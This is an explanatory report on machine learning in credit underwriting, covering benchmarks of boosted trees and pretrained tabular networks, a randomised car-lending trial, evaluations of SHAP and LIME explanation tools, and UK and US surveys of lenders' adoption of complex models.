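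A lender that also fits an unconstrained version would spot an error this large at once. It would probably miss a wrong sign on a weak factor, or a constraint that holds for most borrowers but fails for a few, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation of the effect of card use among borrowers with very short credit histories.

The benchmark compares boosted trees only with other boosted trees. A constrained model may still contain hundreds of trees and need a separate tool to explain a refusal. Koklev's figures therefore show that the constraint reduces predictive performance only slightly, but not how much a lender would lose by returning to a scorecard.

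### The newest neural networks

Until recently, boosted trees usually beat neural networks on tabular data, the kind lenders hold. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans, two of them proprietary, and found that a new type of neural network has narrowly overtaken boosted trees. Its developers train the network in advance on a vast number of tables, most of them artificial. A lender then gives it past loans with their outcomes, together with the new applicants, and it predicts who will default without further fitting.

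| Model | AUC, all 14 datasets | AUC with only 750 loans | AUC when 0.25% default | Average error in predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.08 points too low |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 | 1.27 points too high |
| Pretrained network (TabICLv2) | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.68 points too low |
| Pretrained network (TabPFN-3) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 | 1.42 points too low |

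(The third and fourth columns use subsets of the datasets, so they are comparable only from row to row.)

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13, but its lead over CatBoost is small. The team's statistical test gave a 57 percent probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost by a meaningful margin, which the team set at 0.01 of AUC, and a 43 percent probability that the two are practically equal.

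Across the 14 datasets, logistic regression scored 0.035 below CatBoost and 0.049 below TabPFN-3. Both gaps probably overstate what a lender would lose by keeping a simple model. The benchmark fed logistic regression standardised numbers without banding them, whereas a credit analyst building a scorecard would band them. On the FICO data, banding alone added 0.030. If it added as much here, most of either gap would disappear, but the two experiments used different loans, so the gain may not carry over.

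The pretrained networks have a weakness that AUC doesn't measure. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, or 142 unexpected defaults per 10,000 loans. A lender that uses the network only to rank applicants can accept this error. Others can correct the overall level afterwards, although Baesens and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how well such corrections work when defaults are few.

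These networks are also harder to validate than boosted trees. A bank's reviewers would have to examine both the loans the bank supplied and the pretrained network, which another organisation built. Baesens and colleagues want reviewers to find out whether a factor's apparent effect comes from the bank's own loans or from the earlier training. A new version of the network could change the bank's decisions even if the bank changed nothing. The networks help most when a lender has few loans or few defaults to learn from, and many of those lenders are probably small, with the fewest people able to do this checking.

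### A randomised trial in car lending

Benchmarks measure predictions on old loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied live decisions at one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter with equal probability. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships went through this process and produced some 140,000 loans.

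The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2 percent improvement. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8 percent reduction. Its interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so not all of the extra profit came from choosing better borrowers.

Some of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender restricted loans of more than 125 percent of the car's value to high-risk borrowers, and underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan. They approved many risky loans just under the limit and charged less for them. Three years later, the default rate on the machine's loans in that range was 8 percentage points, or 38 percent, lower than on the underwriters' loans.

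The rest came mostly from difficult cases. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse as loans became riskier and more complex. Jansen and colleagues describe guidelines that the lender gave its underwriters to simplify the many risk factors, so the underwriters in the trial were already working partly from a rule that others could read.

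The trial compared a machine with people, so the 10.2 percent gain doesn't measure what a lender loses by using a simple model. A scorecard also removes a loan officer's desire to win the loan from the decision and weighs the same facts in the same way for every applicant, so it might have captured a good part of the gain. Lenders got that benefit when they moved from loan officers to scorecards decades ago. The trial doesn't show how much boosted trees would add beyond that.

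### Better data or a better method

Lenders that adopt machine learning often start using new data at the same time, such as records from applicants' bank accounts. Comparing the old system with the new one then credits the method with gains that came from the data. To separate them, a lender has to fit both kinds of model to both sets of data. These results are invented:

| AUC | Credit file only | Credit file and bank records |
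|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Replacing the old scorecard with trees fitted to the new data would raise a lender's AUC by 0.08, while a scorecard fitted to the same data would raise it by 0.05. The lender therefore gives up 0.03 in AUC by keeping a checkable model, or 0.02 if it never obtains the bank records.

The real evidence supports the same conclusion. In the credit bureau study by Blattner and colleagues, most of the trees' advantage over the five-factor model came from using more factors. Baesens and colleagues cite earlier research which concluded that the promise of neural networks in lending lies in using new sources such as text, and that more sophisticated modelling of ordinary credit data would gain little. They also cite gains from data on connections between borrowers, and note that the online bank Revolut improved its own network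 by training it on customers' transactions. New sources may help most with people who have short credit histories, because their credit files contain little information.

The gain from new data cannot always be separated from what a lender loses by requiring a model it can check. An analyst can turn a year of bank transactions into an average balance and a count of overdrafts, and a scorecard can give points for both. A neural network can take in the raw transactions and may find patterns that those summaries leave out. A lender that insists on a scorecard gives up any such patterns, and with them part of the gain from the new data.

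### What a tenth of a point is worth

A small improvement in accuracy can be worth far more to a large lender than to a small one. Suppose a lender approves 60,000 loans a year and a more complex model cuts defaults from 3.0 percent to 2.9 percent, or from 1,800 to 1,740. If each default costs $8,000, the lender saves $480,000 a year. A lender that approved fifty times as many loans would save $24 million from the same improvement.

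The complex model saves both lenders $8 per loan, but the cost of checking it does not grow in proportion to the number of loans. If the extra validation, documentation and specialist staff cost $1 million a year, the smaller lender loses $520,000 a year by switching and the larger one gains $23 million. A lender would break even at 125,000 loans a year. A large lender therefore has a reason to adopt a complex model for an improvement that a small lender would be right to ignore, even with the same rules and technology.

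The assumed fall in defaults is modest, about 3 percent of the original number and half the relative reduction in the car loan trial. A lender can't calculate such a figure from a difference in AUC, because it depends on how many applicants the better model moves across the cut-off and what the lender earns from them. This is why the most accurate model in Lessmann's benchmark did not save the most money.

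### What public datasets cannot show

Most published comparisons rely on a few small files. In their earlier draft, Lessmann and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found that they used 1.9 datasets on average, with a median of about 960 loans. Most used the same German and Australian files, so researchers may have designed new methods to do well on them. Public files also tend to have few factors. Lending Club's has eight in Koklev's version, while the credit bureau study used 518. Fewer factors leave fewer interactions for trees to find, which could make complex models look less useful than they are.

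Splitting a dataset at random is another problem, because it tests a model on borrowers from the same period as those it learned from. Koklev did this for four of his five datasets. For the fifth, he trained on Lending Club loans made up to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, as a lender would have to. Baesens and colleagues also used random splits, and they call for tests on later periods. A random split can't show whether a complex model's advantage survives a recession, when some of the patterns it learned may no longer hold.

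Public files also generally record outcomes only for people who got loans. Suppose boosted trees would approve 2,000 applicants whom the old scorecard refused. Those applicants might be the new model's main benefit or its worst mistakes, but the file has no repayment records for them. A trial like the car lender's comes closer to an answer because each side makes its own decisions on similar applicants, but few lenders would accept or refuse people at random for research.

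The files also don't record what lenders spent building, documenting and defending each model. A benchmark fits its logistic regression automatically in seconds, whereas a bank's analysts may spend weeks on the bands of a scorecard. Without those costs, a lender has only one side of the calculation that led to $8 a loan.

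## Tests of explanation tools: whether the stated reasons are true and useful

A lender that uses a complex model may rely on a post hoc explanation tool to find the specific and accurate reasons it must give refused applicants. The tool may misdescribe the model, and even a true reason may not help an applicant dispute the decision or get approved next time.

### How a tool arrives at a reason

SHAP measures how much a factor contributed to a prediction by estimating what the model would have predicted without it. To do this, the software replaces the factor's value with values from a comparison group and averages the resulting predictions.

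The boosted trees in the earlier example subtract 10 points for high card use alone, 20 for a late payment alone and 70 for both together. Suppose the lender compares an applicant who has both problems with 100 past applicants. Fifty of them have neither problem, 20 have only high card use, 20 have only a late payment and 10 have both, so they lose 13 points on average. The applicant loses 70 points, 57 more than average, and SHAP divides those 57 points between the two factors.

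If the software keeps the applicant's card use and borrows the payment records, 70 of the 100 combinations lose 10 points and 30 lose 70, an average of 28. If it keeps her late payment and borrows the card use, the average is 35. Averaging the two orders, as before, gives:

card use = ½ × (28 − 13) + ½ × (70 − 35) = 25

late payment = ½ × (35 − 13) + ½ × (70 − 28) = 32

The late payment comes out as the main reason. Now suppose the lender compares her with 100 people who only just passed. Thirty have neither problem, 10 have only high card use and 60 have only a late payment. They also lose 13 points on average, but keeping her card use now gives an average of 46 and keeping her late payment gives 25:

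card use = ½ × (46 − 13) + ½ × (70 − 25) = 39

late payment = ½ × (25 − 13) + ½ × (70 − 46) = 18

Card use is now the main reason by a wide margin, although the applicant, the model and the 57 points are the same.

Two factors require four averages, but 60 factors would require 2^60, more than a billion billion, so the software tries only a sample of the combinations, and its answer can vary with the sample. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that one common version also borrows each missing value separately. It may change someone's debt without changing their debt-to-income ratio, which tests the model on people who could not exist.

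LIME generates hypothetical applicants similar to the real one and fits a linear model to the credit model's predictions for them, giving more weight to the closest. In the example, clearing the late payment would raise the applicant's score by 60 points, and paying down her cards would raise it by 50. A linear model fitted to her file and those two variations attributes 60 lost points to the late payment and 50 to card use, 110 in total, but the trees deducted only 70. It gives the correct effect of each change alone but overstates their combined effect.

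### A test of seven companies' tools

Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools in a joint project between FinRegLab and Stanford. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools under US lending rules. Their data covered about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models with half of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Factors | AUC |
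|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Even the logistic regression was probably more complex than the models lenders used before machine learning, because software chose its factors and the researchers refined it by hand much less than a lender would.

Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran free versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one factor's values among borrowers and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. The three tasks were finding reasons for refusals, finding the causes of differences between racial groups, and explaining a model's overall behaviour for validation. Not every company attempted every task,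 and the researchers published the results without identifying which company produced which answer.

### Testing reasons without knowing the right ones

For the refusals, each tool had to name four factors for each of 3,000 applicants with a default risk above 10 percent under the boosted trees model. No list of true reasons exists for a model with 652 factors, so the researchers used two indirect tests to check the answers.

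The neighbour test looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named factors. If the model would have approved this neighbour, something other than those four factors must have mattered. The change test improved the four factors and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Both tests were also run on randomly chosen factors for comparison.

| Tool | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
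|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranking only factors that raised risk | 4% | 4 points lower | 9% | 7 points lower |
| LIME | 28% | 1 point higher | 18% | 12 points lower |
| Random factors | 33% | No change | 27% | 1 point higher |

LIME was hardly better than chance on the complex models. On the logistic regression, it lowered the predicted risk more than SHAP did, probably because a straight-line approximation suits a model with one fixed weight per factor.

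How a lender uses SHAP also matters. Two entries ranked factors by the size of their effect, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the risk. On the complex models, one of these entries had 24 percent of its neighbours approved. If a long credit history adds 45 points to an applicant's score and a late payment takes off 30, ranking by size puts the long history first among the reasons for refusal, even though it helped the applicant.

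A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming a close substitute for the factor the model used, but that would not satisfy a law that requires the factors actually scored. The researchers therefore also improved the factors most closely correlated with the named ones. On the complex models, when SHAP ranked only factors that raised risk, improving its named factors lowered the risk more than improving the substitutes in every case. For LIME, this happened 56 percent of the time.

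These results show that some tools find factors that matter to the model. Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that the results do not prove the four factors were the most important. Random picks from 652 factors are an easy benchmark to beat. A lender can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

### Where the tools disagreed

On the complex models, two tools using the better version of SHAP agreed on an average of only 1.8 of four factors for the same applicant, and two tools based on LIME agreed on 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for SHAP and 1.1 for LIME. Some disagreement among the SHAP tools may come from different comparison groups and samples, and one company considered only factors that always push risk in one direction.

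Blattner and Spiess write that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears once related factors are grouped. Their figures support this only for the broadest grouping. When they sorted the factors into 14 types, such as credit limits and severe delinquency, agreement on the complex models rose from 1.8 factors to 2.25. Agreement reached 3.1 when they sorted the factors by loan product alone, but there were only four products. The average for all pairs of tools, good and bad, was higher still, at 3.5. A notice that gave "credit cards" as a reason would probably be too vague to be lawful.

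The reasons also depend on the model. For the same applicant, only 30 percent of the factors that the better version of SHAP named for the boosted trees matched those it named for the larger neural network. Two models of similar accuracy can rely on different factors, so the mismatch isn't necessarily an error in the tool. An applicant who sends the same file to two lenders could therefore receive reasons that are mostly different but all accurate.

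### From a reason to a way of getting approved

The researchers then asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The companies knew which factors a person could change and how much people's factors usually changed in that time.

| Model | Average number of changes per applicant | Applicants who would then pass | Changes beyond the range seen in the data |
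|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages hide large differences between companies. For the boosted trees, one company proposed 235 changes per applicant and got 98 percent of applicants approved, while another proposed four and got 7 percent approved.

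The numbers may overstate the difficulty for a real person. Paying off one credit card alters many of the 652 factors at once, including the current balance and the average balance over the year, so a handful of actions might produce all 62 changes. Many of the 3,000 applicants were also far from the cut-off, and no advice would have got them approved in a year.

The factors in the suggested route mostly differed from the reasons for refusal. For the boosted trees, the two lists shared one factor for the typical applicant and none for over a third of applicants. A serious default can be the true reason for a refusal but useless as advice, because it stays on the person's record. If notices must be both accurate and useful, the law may therefore have to require two separate statements.

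### Discrimination checks and validation

For the discrimination checks, each tool listed ten factors as the largest contributors to the gap in predicted risk between Black and Hispanic applicants and white applicants. The researchers had inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. The best tools combined a factor's association with race and its importance to the model, and they agreed on nearly six of the ten factors for the complex models. Tools that used only the association with race did badly.

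Lenders have traditionally used such lists to drop or alter the worst factors. When the researchers did this with the boosted trees, the best attempt narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the worst attempts reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Other factors in such a large set probably carried much of the same information as the ones removed.

Automated searches for a fairer model did better. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes three. The first trains the model to be accurate and keep the gap small at the same time. The second adds another model that detects disparities and feeds the result back into training. The third tries many combinations of factors and settings without using data on race, and a separate team then compares the results.

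The original boosted trees, with a cut-off at 20 percent risk, approved about 56 percent of minority applicants and 78 percent of white applicants. The fairest models from the three searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and white approvals by 2, 0 and 8. Some of the increase came from looser lending, since the rate of wrongly approving minority applicants who later defaulted also rose by 7 to 16 points. The automated tools raised the ratio of minority to white approval rates by about 0.10 and lowered AUC by about 0.025. The improvement persisted in a new group of applicants with more minority members and more defaults.

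A lender can therefore reduce a disparity without first explaining its cause. It still has to choose among the resulting models, and FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that regulators had not defined how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

For validation, the tools had to name the ten factors that most influenced each model overall, and then explain why the model behaved differently on data from another period. Some tools did both well. Analyses that used a sample of the new data explained the change no better than the original lists of factors, so a bank may not need a special tool to investigate this kind of change.

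The simple models were no more robust than the complex ones when the mix of applicants changed. Blattner and Spiess note that this contradicts what some lenders report from experience. No tool was best at all three tasks, so a bank that approves a tool for validation has to test it separately before using it for notices.

### Whether a reason can show that a refusal was wrong

An applicant who accepts a refusal needs to know what to change, but contesting a refusal requires evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that common explanation methods generally can't supply that evidence. At most, these methods show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

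A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who is using 81 percent of her credit card limit, and the explanation shows that she would have been approved at 79 percent. She could argue that two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision. Even if she is right, the mistake may be the approval at 79 percent rather than her refusal. Similarly, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That suggests a fault in the model, but the lender may still have been right to refuse the loan she asked for.

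Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn a refusal. The simplest is evidence that the applicant's data was wrong. If the lender's own model approves her once her file is corrected, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its model. To show this, she would need to see the data and be able to try other values in the model.

Evidence outside the model's inputs can also justify a reversal. For example, an applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which a model that uses only credit files would miss.

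The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point for training, and different choices could easily have produced a different model. Suppose a lender repeats the process 100 times, and 70 of the models refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. At least 30 models are wrong whichever decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her, assuming her data are correct.

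This figure is less helpful to her than it seems, because it describes the lender's method before the lender settles on a model. Once one of the 70 models has refused her, the split does not show whether the refusal was right. It does give the lender a good reason to have a person review her file.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) also argues for letting people test a model with altered inputs, without requiring the company to disclose how the model works. In its example, a woman learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income, but she still can't check the data, try out a change or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. This is a little too pessimistic for US borrowers, because an applicant refused over a credit report can get a free copy of it, though the report won't show what the lender recorded about her income.

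Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people rights to some of the evidence they describe.

### Whether people can understand the explanations

Blattner and Spiess compared explanation tools with models and did not show the explanations to applicants. They also did not study how lenders turn technical factors into the wording of a notice, partly because the credit bureau required them to hide some factor names. A tool can therefore do well in their tests even if the lender's notice is confusing.

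*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to examine how legal scholars judge such explanations. The scholars found the methods hard to understand, lacking in information and poorly suited to helping people exercise their rights. Whether they considered an explanation lawful depended closely on whether a person could use it to exercise those rights. The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with European data protection law.

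Many applicants would probably struggle more than scholars, who are used to reading difficult material. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field, which ordinary people can't be assumed to have.

More detail could even make a notice more misleading. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large, say $200,000 instead of $50,000. An accurate notice would mention both the late payments and the size of the mortgage. A borrower might take this as advice to pay down the mortgage first, and fall behind on other loans to do it.

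## Surveys and market records: whether lenders kept to simpler models

Lenders that must give reasons for refusing credit can respond in four ways. They can keep the scorecard, use machine learning with constraints such as monotonicity, or use a complex model and explain its decisions afterwards with a tool such as SHAP. They can also leave their credit decisions as they are and use complex models for tasks that don't require reasons, such as detecting stolen cards or choosing which customers to send an offer.

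One bank can do all of these at once, for example by using a scorecard for mortgages, constrained trees for credit cards, an unconstrained model for car loans and a neural network to catch fraud. None of the main surveys sorts lenders by these responses, so any estimate has to come from questions about something slightly different, usually whether a company "uses AI".

### What counts as using AI

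The longest series of surveys comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat customers, have surveyed the industry four times. For the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), they sent questions to 287 companies, and 106 responded. The survey counted a company as a user if machine learning supported its dealings with clients, business decisions or transactions.

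The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) covers 71 responses from 168 companies. It left out simple regression but counted a regression as machine learning if it used a method for selecting factors or shrinking their weights. Of the two nearly identical scorecards that Poretschkin and Naeven built, the one whose factors were chosen by software could have counted as machine learning, but the handmade one would not have.

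The survey's topic had widened to AI, meaning machines that perform tasks which used to need human intelligence, by the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which has 118 responses. The fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. It has 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

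The largest recent international survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It includes 352 financial companies that responded between October 2025 and January 2026, 203 of them fintechs (young, technology-based financial companies). The survey counts logistic regression as "classical machine learning", so a bank that uses only a traditional scorecard could truthfully report using classical machine learning.

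| Survey | Responses | Headline result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2019 | 106 | 67% used it | Models fitted to data with little or no human intervention |
| Bank of England, 2022 | 71 | 72% used or were developing it | Machine learning, without simple regression |
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 | 75% used it | AI of any kind |
| Bank of England, 2026 | 196 | 86% used it | AI of any kind, with changed questions |
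| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025–26 | 352 | 75% were at least piloting it | Classical machine learning, including logistic regression |

The UK results show a steady rise only because the 2022 figure includes companies that were still developing their first system. The 2024 report puts actual use in 2022 at 58 percent, which means use fell from 67 percent over three years and then rose to 75 percent. Companies probably didn't abandon machine learning and take it up again, since different companies replied each time and those without any machine learning were less likely to reply.

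The latest jump in AI use has little to do with lending. Generative AI made up 56 percent of the systems companies reported in 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17 percent of uses. A bank that summarises its emails with a language model counts as an AI user even if its credit decisions still come from a points table.

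### How common each response is

US evidence on lending itself comes mostly from FinRegLab's interviews. In 2021, FinRegLab reported that machine learning models were assessing tens of thousands of US consumers and small businesses each week. By July 2023, it was reporting hundreds of thousands of applicants a week. These rough figures could mean anything from almost no growth to a hundredfold increase, though growth of several times over seems most likely. FinRegLab did not give the total number of applications with either figure, so the share that machine learning decided is unknown.

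FinRegLab found that the use of machine learning was most advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans, with some use in car and small-business lending. Concern about explaining the models affected every stage of the work. Some developers first decided how transparent the model had to be, then chose a method to fit. Some lenders constrained the model in advance, others relied on post hoc tools to explain it, and by 2023 some did both. It isn't clear from the interviews which of the two approaches was more common.

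Post hoc explanation tools appear to have become routine in the UK. In the 2024 survey, boosted trees made up 32 percent of all AI uses, more than three times the share of the next most common type. Among companies that used AI, 81 percent had some method for explaining it, 72 percent used measures of which factors matter most and 64 percent used SHAP. These figures cover uses from insurance pricing to fraud, and a company can apply SHAP to either a constrained or an unconstrained model. Still, a bank that adopted boosted trees for lending in 2024 would already have had the explanation software, and probably staff who knew how to use it. The tools were less common worldwide, where half of the companies in the Cambridge survey used them.

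That survey has the best recent figures for credit. Of the companies that answered, 26 percent had fully deployed AI for credit risk and underwriting, and another 28 percent were piloting or developing it. The 26 percent may understate use among lenders, because many respondents are insurers, payment companies or asset managers that may make no loans. If only 70 percent were lenders, and they included all the companies using AI for credit, the share among lenders would be 37 percent. But the figure could also overstate the use of complex models, because it may include plain logistic regression and the companies keenest on AI were probably the most likely to respond.

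Small lenders, which are underrepresented in most of these surveys, have had less room to change their models. FinRegLab cites a 2020 survey by the consultancy Cornerstone Advisors in which 20 percent of institutions had no in-house staff for credit modelling. Even among large institutions, only 16 percent had four or more full-time modellers. The United States has more than 8,000 banks and credit unions, most of them small, and many buy a score instead of building a model.

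The table below combines this evidence. Its entries are judgments, since nobody has counted lenders in this way.

| Response | Around 2018–2021 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the scorecard | Nearly all small lenders and most large ones | Probably still most lenders by number, and nearly all mortgage lending; a shrinking share of card and personal loan applications |
| Machine learning under constraints | Some card issuers and online lenders | Common among large lenders and fintechs that use machine learning |
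| Complex model with post hoc explanations | Some online lenders and a few banks | Also common in that group, often together with constraints |
| Complex models where no reason is due | The usual starting point for banks | Standard at large banks |

### Credit compared with fraud detection

A bank that uses models for both lending and fraud detection has the same computers, managers and supervisor for both, but its duty to the customer differs. Regulation B generally doesn't treat the refusal of a single card purchase as adverse action, so a bank that blocks a suspicious purchase owes no notice of its reasons. It usually does owe one if it turns down a loan application because it suspects fraud. The 2011 guidance covered both fraud and credit models. If banks avoided complex models mainly because of adverse action notices, they should have adopted them for fraud detection but held back in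 lending.

In the early surveys, lenders kept to simpler models. In 2019, UK companies used machine learning most often to combat money laundering and fraud and to deal with customers, including in marketing. Only "some firms" used it in credit risk management. In the United States, adoption was also slower in credit underwriting than in other financial uses, according to FinRegLab's 2021 press release *Adoption of Machine Learning Underwriting Models in U.S. Credit Markets*.

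By the winter of 2025–26, the gap between AI use in fraud detection and in credit had almost closed. In the Cambridge survey, 57 percent of companies were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54 percent for credit. Full deployment was at 29 and 26 percent. With about 340 companies answering, a gap of three points could be chance. Lenders may even use AI more for credit than for fraud detection, because the fraud figures would include payment companies that never lend. Most of the companies were in emerging and developing economies, where the duty to give reasons varies, so the survey is only weak evidence about the effect of US law.

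Credit accounted for 9 percent of the machine learning applications in the UK's 2022 survey, while customer engagement accounted for 28 percent and risk management for 23 percent. But companies rated 34 percent of the credit applications as critical to their business area, compared with 14 percent of applications overall. A bank may run dozens of marketing models and need only one or two to approve credit cards, so a low count of credit models doesn't show that lenders are reluctant to use machine learning. The Stack, a technology news site, identified credit underwriting and insurance pricing as the most advanced areas in the survey.

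The early gap also had causes other than the notice, including the larger amount of data available to train fraud models. The lender in the earlier example makes 60,000 loans a year and has 1,800 defaults. If the same 60,000 people each make 30 card purchases a month, the lender sees 21.6 million purchases a year. If one in 2,000 is fraudulent, it has 10,800 examples of fraud, six times as many as its defaults. It also learns about most of the fraud within weeks, when customers check their statements, and can update the model before the fraudsters change their methods again. With loans, the lender needs a year or two to find out who defaulted.

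Mistakes also cost less in fraud detection. A bank can fix a wrongly blocked purchase with a phone call, while a bad loan stays on its books for years. Lenders would still have tried machine learning on fraud first, even with no legal duty to explain their decisions.

Capital calculations offer a sharper comparison because a euro-area bank needs its supervisor's permission before using a model for them. In a 2021 discussion paper on machine learning in capital models, the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, drew on a 2019 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association. It reported that banks used machine learning mostly for loan decisions and pricing, then for monitoring loans and collecting debts. They avoided it for capital requirements, stress tests and loan-loss provisions, and saw regulatory requirements as an obstacle because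 the models were harder to interpret and explain.

This is better evidence of a regulatory effect than the fraud comparison. Loan decisions and capital calculations both use default estimates based on much the same data, so differences in the number of examples or how quickly results arrive can't explain much of the gap. The rule involved is also much stricter than the duty to send a notice. Since banks must also use their capital ratings when approving loans, the effect may have spread to some lending decisions.

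### Banks compared with nonbank lenders

US banks and nonbank lenders must both give applicants reasons when they deny credit, but only banks are subject to the model risk guidance. If the guidance slowed banks' adoption of complex models, we would expect nonbank lenders to have adopted them sooner.

FinRegLab found that machine learning was more established among nonbank lenders than among banks in 2021. It attributed this to nonbanks' reliance on digital business, their newer lending platforms, and differences in the nature and maturity of risk management and oversight. Only the last has much to do with model risk guidance. An online personal lender founded in 2012, for example, has no 1990s mainframe to replace and needs to give customers a reason to choose it over their bank, regardless of the guidance. FinRegLab did not estimate how much each factor contributed.

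In the UK's 2022 survey, nonbank lenders rated 42 percent of their machine learning applications as critical to the business area, compared with 12 percent for banks. But only five nonbank lenders in the survey used or were developing machine learning, compared with 18 banks, and the share tends to be higher for companies that do one thing. For example, a bank with 50 applications might consider six critical, including two that approve loans, which gives a share of 12 percent. A nonbank lender with five applications, of which only the two that approve loans are critical, would have a share of 40 percent even if it lent in exactly the same way.

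The timing in the UK is also evidence against model risk rules as the main cause. The gap between banks and nonbank lenders had opened before the Bank of England's general statement on model risk took effect in May 2024. In 2022, banks faced narrower rules, mainly on capital models and stress tests.

In the Cambridge survey, similar shares of fintechs (76 percent) and traditional institutions (73 percent) were at least piloting classical machine learning. However, 19 percent of fintechs had reached the most advanced stage, at which AI transforms the organisation, compared with 6 percent of traditional institutions. Data problems may explain this gap as much as supervision does, since 49 percent of traditional institutions named data availability and quality as an obstacle, compared with 34 percent of fintechs. Fintechs include payment and investment companies, so they are an imperfect stand-in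 for nonbank lenders. In the United States, some online lenders arrange loans that a partner bank formally makes, and the bank then has to satisfy its own examiners about the model.

The type of loan seems to have mattered more to lenders' choice of model than whether the lender was a bank. Banks issue most US credit cards and were subject to the 2011 guidance, yet FinRegLab names credit cards among the markets where machine learning is most advanced. Nonbank companies make more than half of US home loans, and the guidance doesn't apply to them, yet they kept using a credit score about twenty years old.

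### Why mortgage lenders kept an old score

Most US mortgage lenders sell their loans soon after making them. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that package loans into guaranteed securities. They have long required lenders to supply a type of FICO score known as Classic FICO. Each of the three national credit bureaus calculates its own Classic FICO score, using a version that dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. A lender with all three scores normally uses the middle one.

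FICO released new scores in 2009, 2014 and 2020, and many card issuers and car lenders moved to them. VantageScore, a rival company owned by the credit bureaus, released the fourth version of its score in 2017. The most recent scores use trended data, which cover roughly two years of balances and payments instead of a single snapshot. They can distinguish a borrower who is steadily paying off a card from one whose debt is growing, even if both owe $4,000 today.

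Explainability can't account for the delay. Like Classic FICO, the newer scores come with reasons that a lender can put in an adverse action notice. Classic FICO was also no easier for outsiders to read, since FICO keeps the formula secret. But mortgage investors can check its record, because they have decades of data on how many borrowers in each score band defaulted.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set fees by credit score, mortgage insurers use the score to set premiums, and investors use it to predict how many borrowers will default or pay off their loans early. Suppose the fee is 0.5 percent of the loan for scores of 740 or more and 0.9 percent for scores from 720 to 739. On a $300,000 loan, a borrower with 735 on the old score and 745 on the new one would pay $1,500 instead of $2,700, although her risk is the same. If lenders could choose between the two scores, they would submit the higher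 one, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would collect less money for the same loans. They therefore have to recalculate their fees before accepting the new score, and insurers and investors have to adjust their models.

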